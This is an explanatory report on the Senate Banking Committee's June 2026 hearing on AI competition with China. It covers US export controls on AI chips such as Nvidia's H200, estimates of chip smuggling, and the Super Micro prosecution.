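# The Senate Banking Committee's June 2026 hearing on AI and competition with China

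## The hearing: the committee, the witnesses and what senators said

On June 11, 2026, the US Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, known as the Senate Banking Committee, held a hearing on artificial intelligence (AI) titled "AI and the American Dream: Promoting Innovation, Affordability, and American Dominance". Tim Scott, a Republican from South Carolina, chaired it. Four witnesses from a trade association and three research institutes testified. Senators of both parties warned that the United States could lose its lead in AI to China. They agreed much less on regulation, the power of large technology companies and the conduct of the Trump administration.

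The Indian news agency IANS summed up the hearing as a warning that America would lose its edge unless it strengthened "safeguards" around AI. The agency's account shows that the word chiefly meant export controls, which limit the American technology that companies may sell abroad, rather than rules to make AI models safe. By that account, a central question was whether existing controls keep advanced AI chips out of China, and the bills that senators promoted all concern chips or the machines that make them.

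The safeguards with support from both parties were limits on trade rather than safety rules for AI models, such as the one Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, had proposed the day before. Huamani (2026) reported in *Senate Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence* that Amodei wanted models to go through technical testing and auditing, as aircraft do, and wanted developers to hold back any model that fell short. Model safety was a minor topic at the hearing. One witness asked Congress to fund the government center that assesses the most capable models, and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the committee's senior Democrat, had complained in a letter that week that the administration's new review of models was optional.

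### Why a banking committee deals with chips

The standing rules of the U.S. Senate assign the committee proposed legislation on banks, export controls, the promotion of foreign trade and federal monetary policy, among other subjects. The committee therefore oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, and BIS officials have testified before it for years. Estevez (2022), then head of the bureau, explained its mission to the committee in July 2022, and Kendler (2024), then the official in charge of export administration, testified two years later. Because the committee also oversees banks and financial markets, one morning's hearing could cover smuggled chips, mortgage applications and the debt financing new data centers.

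A hearing collects testimony but does not change the law. Witnesses submit written statements, summarize them aloud and answer questions from each senator in turn. To advance a bill, the committee must hold a markup, a meeting at which members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full Senate. A majority of the committee must be physically present for that vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Standing Committees' Rules on Legislative Activities and Executive Business*. If the committee approves the bill, it must still pass the Senate and the House and, normally, be signed by the president.

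Nothing said at the June 11 hearing changed what Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, may sell to China. But a hearing can put people on the record, and it lets members publicly press the chairman. Warren used this one to ask Scott, the chairman, to mark up three export control bills within the month. Scott responded by asking whether she yielded the rest of her time, which she did not.

### Compute, AI chips and export controls

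Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Flynn (2026), one of the four witnesses, explained to the committee why it matters. A model learns patterns from large amounts of text, images, code or other data, and uses them to predict the most likely useful response to a user's request. Developers have improved models quickly by adding data, refining the design and using more compute.

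An AI chip is a processor built for AI work, such as Nvidia's H200 or the Chinese company Huawei's Ascend chips. Flynn pointed out that chips are only part of compute, because they cannot train anything without power, cooling, networking and a data center.

Another witness, Feith (2026), said talent, capital, energy, data and compute will decide the competition with China, and judged that compute will probably matter most. More compute lets a developer train larger models, run more experiments and deploy more powerful systems. Feith granted that China has excellent engineers and enormous energy resources. Compute is attractive to lawmakers because it depends on physical goods that China cannot yet make as well or in the same quantity, and a government can try to withhold those goods. Talent and data are much harder to withhold.

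Export controls forbid companies to sell or send certain goods, software or technology abroad without an export license, which is government permission for a particular sale. BIS decides which products, destinations and buyers require a license, and it can approve an application, refuse it or attach conditions. A rule's practical effect depends heavily on these decisions, so the same wording could amount to a ban if BIS refuses every application or only to paperwork if it approves them all.

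In a July 2026 letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published, Warren cited reports that BIS had stopped issuing licenses on time. Flynn had warned in June that delays, or even the perception of them, make foreign customers doubt American suppliers. The bureau is also small for its job, and Flynn supported increasing its budget by $215 million, which Flynn described as a 90% rise. That implies a budget of roughly $240 million a year before the increase.

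BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that may not receive controlled US goods without a license. The list covers only the organizations it names, so a listed Chinese company can still buy through an unlisted affiliate, according to Feith. Controls also apply to the physical product, so a Chinese company can rent computing power through the cloud without any chips entering China. This is called remote access, and the chips may be in Southeast Asia or in Ashburn, Virginia.

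### The four witnesses

Mike Flynn is a senior vice president and counsel at the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group of 80 companies that includes chipmakers, cloud providers and developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Its members include OpenAI, Google, Intel and Microsoft. Flynn argued that Congress should give BIS clear direction, staff and money, but should not itself write technical limits into statute, because they would remain in law for years while the technology changed. He also wanted the government to help American companies sell abroad and to bring allies into any new controls, because controls that the United States applies alone let foreign competitors take the business.

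The group's members sell the products in question, so they have a commercial interest in flexible rules, but the argument about allies does not depend on that interest. Feith, who wanted much tighter controls, made nearly the same point about chipmaking equipment, saying that American restrictions cannot fully work while Dutch and Japanese suppliers keep selling machines and servicing to China.

David Feith is a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a think tank. He was a deputy assistant secretary of state for East Asian and Pacific affairs and, until 2025, senior director for technology and national security on President Trump's National Security Council. He argued that the United States has a large advantage over China in compute and that export controls preserve it. He said unclear rules, smuggling and weak enforcement are now eroding that advantage, so Congress should pass a package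 of bills and supervise BIS more closely.

Feith's criticism is harder to attribute to partisanship than Warren's. He praised the administration's stated policy of keeping the most advanced American chips out of China, but told the committee that the administration had not put it into practice. When Warren asked how worried the country should be about chips falling into the wrong hands, Feith answered "very worried". His reasons included military use, domestic repression and the ability of Chinese cloud companies with American chips to compete against American cloud companies in other countries.

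Will Rinehart is a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that takes no institutional positions, so he spoke for himself. In *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart 2026), he argued that AI brings large but uneven gains on individual tasks, often the largest for less experienced workers. He wrote that those gains do not automatically raise whole companies' productivity or their workers' wages, and that Congress should plan for several possible outcomes and collect better data. Because he was addressing the Banking Committee, he attached an appendix on the economics of compute.

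Sarah Myers West is co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group founded in 2017, and a former senior adviser on AI at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Myers West argued that a small group of companies controls the AI industry and is financing its growth with increasingly risky debt, while the public bears the losses if the investments fail. She urged Congress to act before a crisis by providing relief for household budgets, overseeing AI companies more closely and ending what she regards as a bailout that is arguably already under way.

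Myers West goes further than the usual warning about a bubble, arguing that the industry's plans could cause harm even if they succeed, through higher prices, lost jobs and lower-paid work.

None of the four witnesses worked for the government or for an AI company. Warren had invited Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, but he refused to come.

### The opening statements of Scott and Warren

The Senate Banking Committee published Scott's remarks in *Chairman Scott Leads AI Hearing Focused on Affordability, American Innovation, and National Security* (2026) and Warren's in *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026).

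| Subject | Scott | Warren |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | The United States "cannot afford" to let it gain a technological edge; Huawei is trying to displace American technology worldwide | It is working "feverishly" on AI, including weapons that it could turn on the United States |
| Export controls | Rules should be "clear and concise", let American companies compete abroad and deny adversaries useful tools | The country had strong controls and the administration is relaxing them |
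| Regulation | Lawmakers should ask whether a rule would hold back lending by community banks, the growth of startups or families' access to credit | Congress can no longer be "a bystander" |
| Companies | Entrepreneurs and small businesses, not "government bureaucracy", will make life more affordable | A few giants are concentrating ownership and trying to rewrite the rules that govern them |
| Workers | They need tools, training and opportunity | A tax on AI should pay for free education, apprenticeships and new jobs |
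| Trump administration | No mention | It is corrupt and gives the technology giants what they want |

The two shared a goal on China and broadly agreed on export controls as the means. They agree less than it appears, because Scott's formula for those controls has two parts that can conflict. If Nvidia sells chips to a Chinese company, an American business is competing in the global market, but it is also quite possibly giving an adversary a useful tool. Scott did not say which consideration should take priority.

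Warren did, and so did Feith, who told the committee that a high share of China's chip market is the wrong measure of success. He argued that the sales would help Chinese companies train better models and build stronger cloud services, which would then compete with American products in the rest of the world. Flynn put more weight on revenue, saying that sales abroad pay for research and factories at home. He cited an industry figure that about three-quarters of American semiconductor sales in 2023 were outside the United States. That figure covers all foreign customers, so it does not show how much American companies would lose by giving up China.

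Scott worried that rules could slow the use of AI or push innovation overseas. He said AI could save a family in North Charleston, South Carolina, time and money on a mortgage, or protect a senior in Columbia from fraud, and that about 20% of small businesses already use it to lower their costs. Warren spoke of rising electricity bills for households near data centers, AI companies borrowing from investment funds that in turn borrow from banks, and workers who may lose their jobs. Scott also wanted Congress to "mitigate major risks", and Warren said that AI "holds tremendous promise". They agreed that workers will need training, but only Warren said where the money should come from.

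Before the hearing, Warren and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, also introduced a bill that would direct a federal research office to collect data on how exposed financial companies are to AI, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Ahead of Committee Hearing on AI and the American Dream* (2026).

The sharpest difference was over the administration. Warren said that American policy on chip exports appeared to be for sale, and listed Nvidia's $1 million donation to Trump's inauguration, Huang's donation toward the president's new ballroom and Huang's seat on Air Force One for the summit with Xi Jinping, China's leader. If accurate, these facts establish access but not that money bought a decision. Warren herself hedged, saying that if it was not bribery, "it sure smells like it". Her narrower charge, that the administration has loosened the controls, is better supported,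 since Feith, who used to work for that administration, described the same loosening.

### What other senators said

Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, spoke most strongly against China. He said that no contest matters more for America's future (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, South China Morning Post). Banks argued that the leading nation in AI will "set the terms of the world's economy" and hold the military high ground. He had joined Warren in sponsoring a ban on exports of advanced AI chips to China, so he saw the urgency as a reason for tighter controls. Pete Ricketts, a Republican from Nebraska, and Andy Kim, a Democrat from New Jersey, had also joined Warren on a bill about chipmaking equipment.

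Several other Republicans argued, according to IANS, that restricting American companies too aggressively could help their Chinese competitors. This argument can be made against domestic regulation, because rules at home slow the companies that have to stay ahead, and against export controls, because lost sales slow them too. Feith accepted the argument against domestic regulation but rejected it against export controls. He argued that a light touch at home has never obliged the United States to sell its most sensitive technology to hostile powers, and said by comparison that Washington would not have sold rockets to the Soviet Union.

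Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, also took part (Office of Senator Rounds, *Rounds Discusses AI at Senate Banking Committee Hearing*, 2026). Angela Alsobrooks, a Democrat from Maryland, spoke mostly about trust. She agreed that the United States should lead the world in AI, and added that for families and workers the technology "cannot just be happening around them or to them" (Office of Senator Angela Alsobrooks, 2026). Drawing her examples from the committee's ordinary business, she said that a family applying for a loan or buying a home has to be able to trust the system it is dealing with.

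The general press paid little attention to that side of the hearing, but lenders followed it. CUSO Magazine's *Senate Banking Committee Holds Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for the credit union industry, presented the hearing as being about AI in financial services and hardly mentioned chips. It quoted a letter to the committee from America's Credit Unions, a trade association whose members already use AI to speed up loan decisions and detect fraud. The association asked Congress not to take a "stringent stance", arguing that strict rules would burden small lenders more than the largest institutions. It preferred pilot programs, waivers and no-action letters, in which a regulator promises not to penalize a company for trying something specified. This position is close to Scott's test for regulation. A heavily supervised industry could also be expected to take it, particularly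 one that competes with more lightly supervised financial technology companies.

### Warren's request for Bessent and Lutnick

On June 8, three days before the hearing, Warren wrote to Scott to welcome it and to ask for another as soon as possible with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other administration officials, who would not be at this one. Warren gave four reasons in the letter, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published.

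- Electricity bills were rising even though AI companies had promised the White House in March not to pass the cost of their data centers on to consumers. Warren wanted officials to explain why a voluntary pledge was enough.
- An executive order of June 2 on advanced AI and cybersecurity had set up a review of new models that companies may decline. Bessent had reportedly played a leading part in drafting it, and Warren accused him of weakening the supervision of banks at the same time.
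- AI companies were borrowing heavily in opaque debt markets. Bessent heads the Financial Stability Oversight Council, the group of federal regulators that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole.
- On May 31 BIS had posted a notice that it would enforce a license requirement for advanced chips sold to companies with headquarters in China. Warren, citing Bloomberg, wrote that earlier gaps in the rules may have let such companies buy servers with Nvidia's best chips legally in most other countries, and she wanted Lutnick to answer for it.

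The letter's language is partisan, but its request had a practical basis. The four witnesses could describe and criticize policy, but they could not say what BIS had licensed or what it had told exporters before the May 31 notice. In his testimony, Feith asked Congress to obtain a full accounting of what had shipped, to whom, and with what guidance from BIS, and only the Commerce Department could supply one.

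A ranking member can request a hearing but cannot schedule one. But the export control law lets either the chairman or the ranking member demand information from BIS, and Warren used that power in July, as the Senate Banking Committee announced in *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that by early December the committee had authorized a subpoena for Lutnick's testimony in case he did not appear voluntarily on December 17.

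## Which AI chips American companies may sell to China

American companies need a license from BIS to sell advanced AI chips to buyers in China. As of December 2026, BIS will consider applications for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. It normally refuses applications for stronger chips, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Even so, legal sales have been small. Two Chinese companies had reportedly received about 20,000 H200s between them by mid-August, and in November Nvidia announced that it would ship no more.

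### How BIS decides on a sale

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell 10,000 H200s for a data center in mainland China. It first calculates the chip's total processing performance (TPP), which BIS uses to measure a chip's power. TPP is roughly the number of operations the chip can carry out each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by bit length cancels out most of that gain. An H200 carries out 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* puts its TPP at 15,832.

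The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets the thresholds for needing a license. A chip needs a license for China if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800. It also needs one if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density, which is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, is at least 5.92. The density test makes it harder for a buyer to assemble the same computing power from many small chips.

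The H200's TPP is far above 4,800, so Nvidia has to apply for a license. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security would have reviewed the application under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would expect to refuse unless the applicant gave it a strong reason not to. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with a case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory, and it often limits how fast the chip can run a finished model.

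The H200's bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second is well under the limit. The MI325X, made by Nvidia's competitor AMD, narrowly qualifies by Introl's figures, with a TPP of 20,800 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. Blackwell data center chips exceed both limits.

| Proposed sale, as of December 2026 | How BIS reviews the application |
| --- | --- |
| H200, MI325X or a less advanced chip, shipped from the United States to a user in China | Case by case, if the exporter certifies that it meets the conditions |
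| The same chips, shipped to China from another country | Presumption of denial |
| The same chips, for a Chinese company's site outside China | Presumption of denial |
| A Blackwell data center chip, for a user in China | Presumption of denial |
| Advanced chips for a foreign data center that rents large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | Case by case, under a rule of November 2026 |

The exporter applies, not the Chinese buyer. To get the case-by-case review, it must certify among other things that:

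- the exports will not delay any American customer's order, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for American users;
- the computing power it exports to China in that product will be no more than 50% of what it has shipped to customers in the United States since the product's launch;
- the chips are not for military or weapons use, and no company on the Entity List will take part in the sale or get remote access;
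- the buyer has described its physical security and how it screens its own cloud customers, and has listed any remote users from China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran;
- an independent American laboratory will test each shipment on US soil before it leaves, which it may do by sampling.

The 50% cap covers the whole life of a product. If American customers had received one million H200s, for example, Nvidia could export up to 500,000 to China. The allowance stops growing once American customers move on to newer chips. A new chip designed only for China would get no allowance, because it would have no American sales.

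An applicant that meets every condition is entitled to the review but not to a license. BIS and the other agencies that examine applications can still refuse. Nvidia can respond before a refusal becomes final and can appeal to the under secretary who runs BIS. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year, since companies rarely apply when they expect a refusal.

When President Trump announced the H200 policy on December 8, 2025, he said the US government would allow the sales in exchange for a 25% fee, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. BIS did not include the fee in its January rule. The analysis discusses the rule together with an action under Section 232, a law that lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. The testing requirement connects the two because it brings Nvidia's chips, which are made in Taiwan, into the United States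 before they go to China. This gives the government an opportunity to charge an import duty.

### How the rules changed from 2022 to 2026

BIS first restricted AI chips for China on October 7, 2022. Its original test combined processing power with the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia could keep selling to China by making versions with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped connection speed from the test and added performance density. Nvidia responded with the H20, a chip for the Chinese market that stayed within the new processing limits but had fast memory. The memory made the H20 useful for running models on a large scale, as Feith told the committee.

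The Biden administration added more rules in its last weeks. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) extended the controls to more foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), a law firm's guide, treats it as the first in a series of rules that continued into the early months of Trump's second term. The series included the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licenses for AI chips worldwide, with terms that varied by group of countries. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that rule.

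The new administration was stricter than its predecessor at first. In April 2025 it blocked the H20, a weakened chip that Biden's rules had allowed. It reversed that decision in July, and in December it approved sales of the H200, a much stronger chip that Feith called far beyond anything China can produce at scale. These changes support Feith's complaint that policy became less clear. Nvidia and its Chinese customers and competitors had to make plans during those eight months without knowing what the government would decide next.

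BIS can change direction this quickly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it issue rules without first publishing a proposal and collecting comments. This speed helps when a company finds a way around a limit, but it also lets BIS end a license policy as quickly as it adopted it.

The administration defended the H200 decision on economic grounds. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a bureau press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Trump said the policy would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. If Chinese companies buy few of the chips, the policy would bring in little money and create few jobs, but it would also do less of the harm that Feith feared.

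Feith acknowledged that the conditions BIS attached in January were relatively restrictive. The January rule is consistent with Trump's public position in November 2025 that China should not get Blackwell chips.

BIS then tightened its rules twice in 2026, first with the May 31 notice that Warren raised in her letter to Scott. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said in the notice that the license requirement for companies headquartered in China predated the AI Diffusion Rule and had never lapsed, although their overseas subsidiaries had apparently been buying Blackwells without licenses.

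The second and larger change was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19. (It uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence" because an executive order changed the term.) An exporter now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H200s, which is a modest number for a commercial data center.

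Data centers that already rent out more than this have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. Foreign chip factories have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they make for certain designers falls outside the controls. BIS also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after announcing that it would not enforce it.

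The November rule took effect before anyone could comment on it, but BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and could still revise details such as the 12 million threshold. None of the changes that Morrison Foerster lists affects the case-by-case review of H200s.

Warren's charge at the hearing that the administration was relaxing the controls was fair about the H200 decision but is less accurate about policy in December. BIS now lets companies apply to sell a stronger chip than it did under Biden, but it also restricts renting compute, which Biden's administration tried to do only in its final days. Feith's complaint in June that nobody had dealt with remote access is also out of date, although it is not yet clear how well BIS can enforce a rule about what happens inside foreign data centers.

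### The Entity List and the Affiliates Rule

The TPP limits depend on the product, while the Entity List restricts sales to particular buyers. Suppliers usually need a license to sell a listed company any item under US export rules, including items that other Chinese companies can buy freely. A listing adds little for the strongest AI chips, because exporters need a license to sell those to any buyer in China. It matters more for machine parts and ordinary electronics. It also matters for the H200, because an exporter cannot get the case-by-case review if a listed company is a party to the sale.

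On September 30, 2025, BIS published the Affiliates Rule to stop listed companies from buying through unlisted affiliates. The rule automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by listed companies, so suppliers would have had to check who owned their customers.

The rule had been in effect for about six weeks when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended it on November 10, 2025. Feith testified that the administration had shelved it after Beijing threatened to retaliate.

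Events a year later support Feith's explanation. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension until January 10, 2027. According to *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Beijing extended by two months its own suspension of several measures, including additional tariffs, port fees, export controls on 16 American entities and restrictions on another 11 companies. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) likewise presents the American extension as part of the trade truce.

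The administration is in effect using the Affiliates Rule as leverage in tariff negotiations. Suspending it may be a reasonable trade, depending on what the Chinese measures would have cost American companies. But BIS wrote the rule for security reasons, and its suspension now depends on those negotiations. If they fail, the rule could return on January 11 with little warning for suppliers.

Feith also told the committee that new Entity List additions in 2026 were "on track to be the lowest in a decade". He gave no count, and the pace could still change in the second half of the year. He named obvious candidates that BIS had left off: SMEE (China's leading maker of lithography machines), companies that act for it, and dozens of factories that reportedly make chips for Huawei.

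BIS had reportedly restricted business with one Chinese chip factory through "is-informed" letters, in which it privately tells particular suppliers that they need a license. The letters bind only the suppliers who receive them, so Feith considered them a poor substitute for public listings. The number of additions to the list is only a rough measure of how strict BIS is. A single rule covering affiliates could restrict more companies than years of individual listings, so the suspension of that rule is probably the more serious of Feith's two complaints about the list.

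### How many chips China has received legally

Warren told the hearing that Congress could not stand by as "millions more American chips are sent to China", according to the Senate Banking Committee's transcript. She did not specify which chips or over what period. Feith said in his written testimony that China had not received any H200s as of April.

On July 14 Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). He included Hong Kong as well as the mainland (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). The number of Chinese buyers with American approval was growing by then (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026), so a lack of American licenses cannot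 fully explain why so few chips had arrived.

The first substantial deliveries came that summer. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), published on August 19. Reuters was relaying a Financial Times report that relied on two unnamed people. The deliveries were about a tenth of the 100,000 chips that the US government had cleared each company to buy.

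If Warren meant legal sales of H200s, the statement was wrong when she made it. The 20,000 chips reported since then are 1% of two million. The total would be higher with H20s and other weaker chips, and much higher with smuggled ones. But even the highest smuggling estimate that Feith gave the committee was 1.6 million H100-equivalents in total through 2025. Warren's claim that large numbers of chips had reached China after being sold elsewhere was better supported.

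Beijing has held back legal sales at least as much as Washington has. When BIS released the H200 rule on January 13, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) cited a remark by David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, that China was "rejecting" the chip. In June Feith offered several possible reasons. Some officials in Beijing might want to make Chinese developers rely on Huawei. Others might be holding out for Blackwells, or see no need for H200s because Chinese companies were already getting better chips by other means.

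Beijing's later terms for admitting the chips best fit the first of these reasons. It issued import licenses case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*), and Reuters reported that it wanted companies to keep the hardware outside the mainland to support domestic chipmakers. If Beijing had mainly been waiting for a better offer, it would have had less reason to care where the chips went.

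Chinese regulators told companies that they could send the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China, so a shipment there can get the case-by-case review, whereas a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia would face a presumption of denial. But Hong Kong does not have enough electricity to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. A Chinese company with American approval for 100,000 H200s could therefore be unable to use most of them.

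In late August, Nvidia was still forecasting no data center revenue from China even though the first H200s had shipped, as Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*. On November 17, Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and new interim chief executive, said the company would no longer ship licensed Hopper-generation chips, including the H200, to China, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the next quarter assumes no sales of data center computing products there, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

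Flynn told the committee that sales abroad pay for research and factories at home. Nvidia, at least, has not needed sales to China to grow. It reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion, up 110% from a year earlier, for the quarter in which it had expected none from China.

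## How restricted chips reach Chinese companies

Chinese companies use far more computing power from restricted American chips than BIS has licensed for them. Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, described four ways they may get it: buying smuggled chips, buying through subsidiaries outside China, renting compute through the cloud, and ordering chips from foreign factories such as TSMC's in Taiwan. Smuggling is a crime, renting was generally legal until November 2026, and lawyers have interpreted the rules on subsidiaries differently. Feith raised the factory orders only as a possibility.

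### Smuggling

Until November 2026, a company in Malaysia or Thailand could usually import Nvidia's best chips without an American license if it had no Chinese parent. A smuggler could therefore recruit such a company, have it order servers supposedly for its own use, and ship them on to China. Dealers in China sell the chips fairly openly because Chinese law does not forbid it.

Nobody knows how many chips arrive this way. *Diversion and resale* (2026), published in April by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, estimated the total through 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022. The median estimate was about 660,000, roughly a third of all the compute in China. For comparison, the H20s that China imported legally before Washington blocked them in April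 2025 came to about 220,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch combined two separate estimates. The first starts from chips that leave the legal supply chain. Epoch added up the cases in indictments and news investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

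The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in the Chinese market (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who import without a dealer.

| Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled through 2025 | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From chips leaving the legal supply chain | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
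| From the resale market in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The first estimate is wide mainly because Epoch had to guess what share of smuggling becomes known. It assumed between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. At 80%, there is one hidden chip for every four known ones, while at 10% there are nine for every known one.

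The combined range is narrower than either of the others because averaging two estimates cancels out some of their errors. This works only if the errors are largely independent, but some of the same cases appear in both estimates. Agreement with earlier work is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimates share a source. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents by building on a 2024 estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and Epoch took many of its assumptions about dealers from the same place.

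Smuggling seems to have grown quickly. According to Epoch's median estimates, the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, while their total computing power tripled because smugglers had switched to Blackwell chips. Epoch attributes part of the growth to the H20 ban of April 2025, which gave Chinese buyers a reason to seek other sources. A tighter rule can therefore increase smuggling even while it reduces the total that China receives.

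Two cases make up about 90% of the documented total. The larger, 141,000 H100-equivalents, involves servers from Super Micro Computer, a California company. The other, 111,000, involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to news reports that Epoch used, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 were smuggled into China. Megaspeed denies illegally diverting chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

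### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send Super Micro's servers to China without licenses. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun worked with them as a broker. The indictment refers to Super Micro only as a manufacturer and does not charge it.

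The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that the defendants had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for itself and helped it produce false documents to support that claim. The servers, often assembled in the United States, allegedly went through Taiwan to Southeast Asia, where a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

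The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers to get through inspections. Security cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto the dummies. According to prosecutors, the group used the dummies for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025 and again for a Commerce Department inspection that December. An inspector who checks only boxes and serial numbers could miss such a swap. The proposed Chip Security Act would address this kind of weakness with tracking measures built into the technology.

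Feith told the committee about a $2.5 billion scheme, a figure that represents what the Southeast Asian company spent on servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers ended up in China, so Epoch assumed that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth did. The only specific amount prosecutors say went to China is at least $510 million worth, in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

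Sun pleaded guilty on October 8 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Super Micro had by then dismissed Sun and cut ties with the other two, and said the case had not affected its business. The plea is strong evidence of a scheme and strengthens the largest entry in Epoch's list of cases, but it does not establish how much reached China or what Liaw did.

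Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The court moved his trial from November to March 2027 after the defense disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

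### New evidence on smuggling since June

Feith complained in June that the Commerce Department had apparently not added anyone to the Entity List or opened any known major investigation in response to the Super Micro indictment. Prosecutors had been more active. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes a separate case, in which the defendants allegedly planned to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips in California and ship them to China through Thailand.

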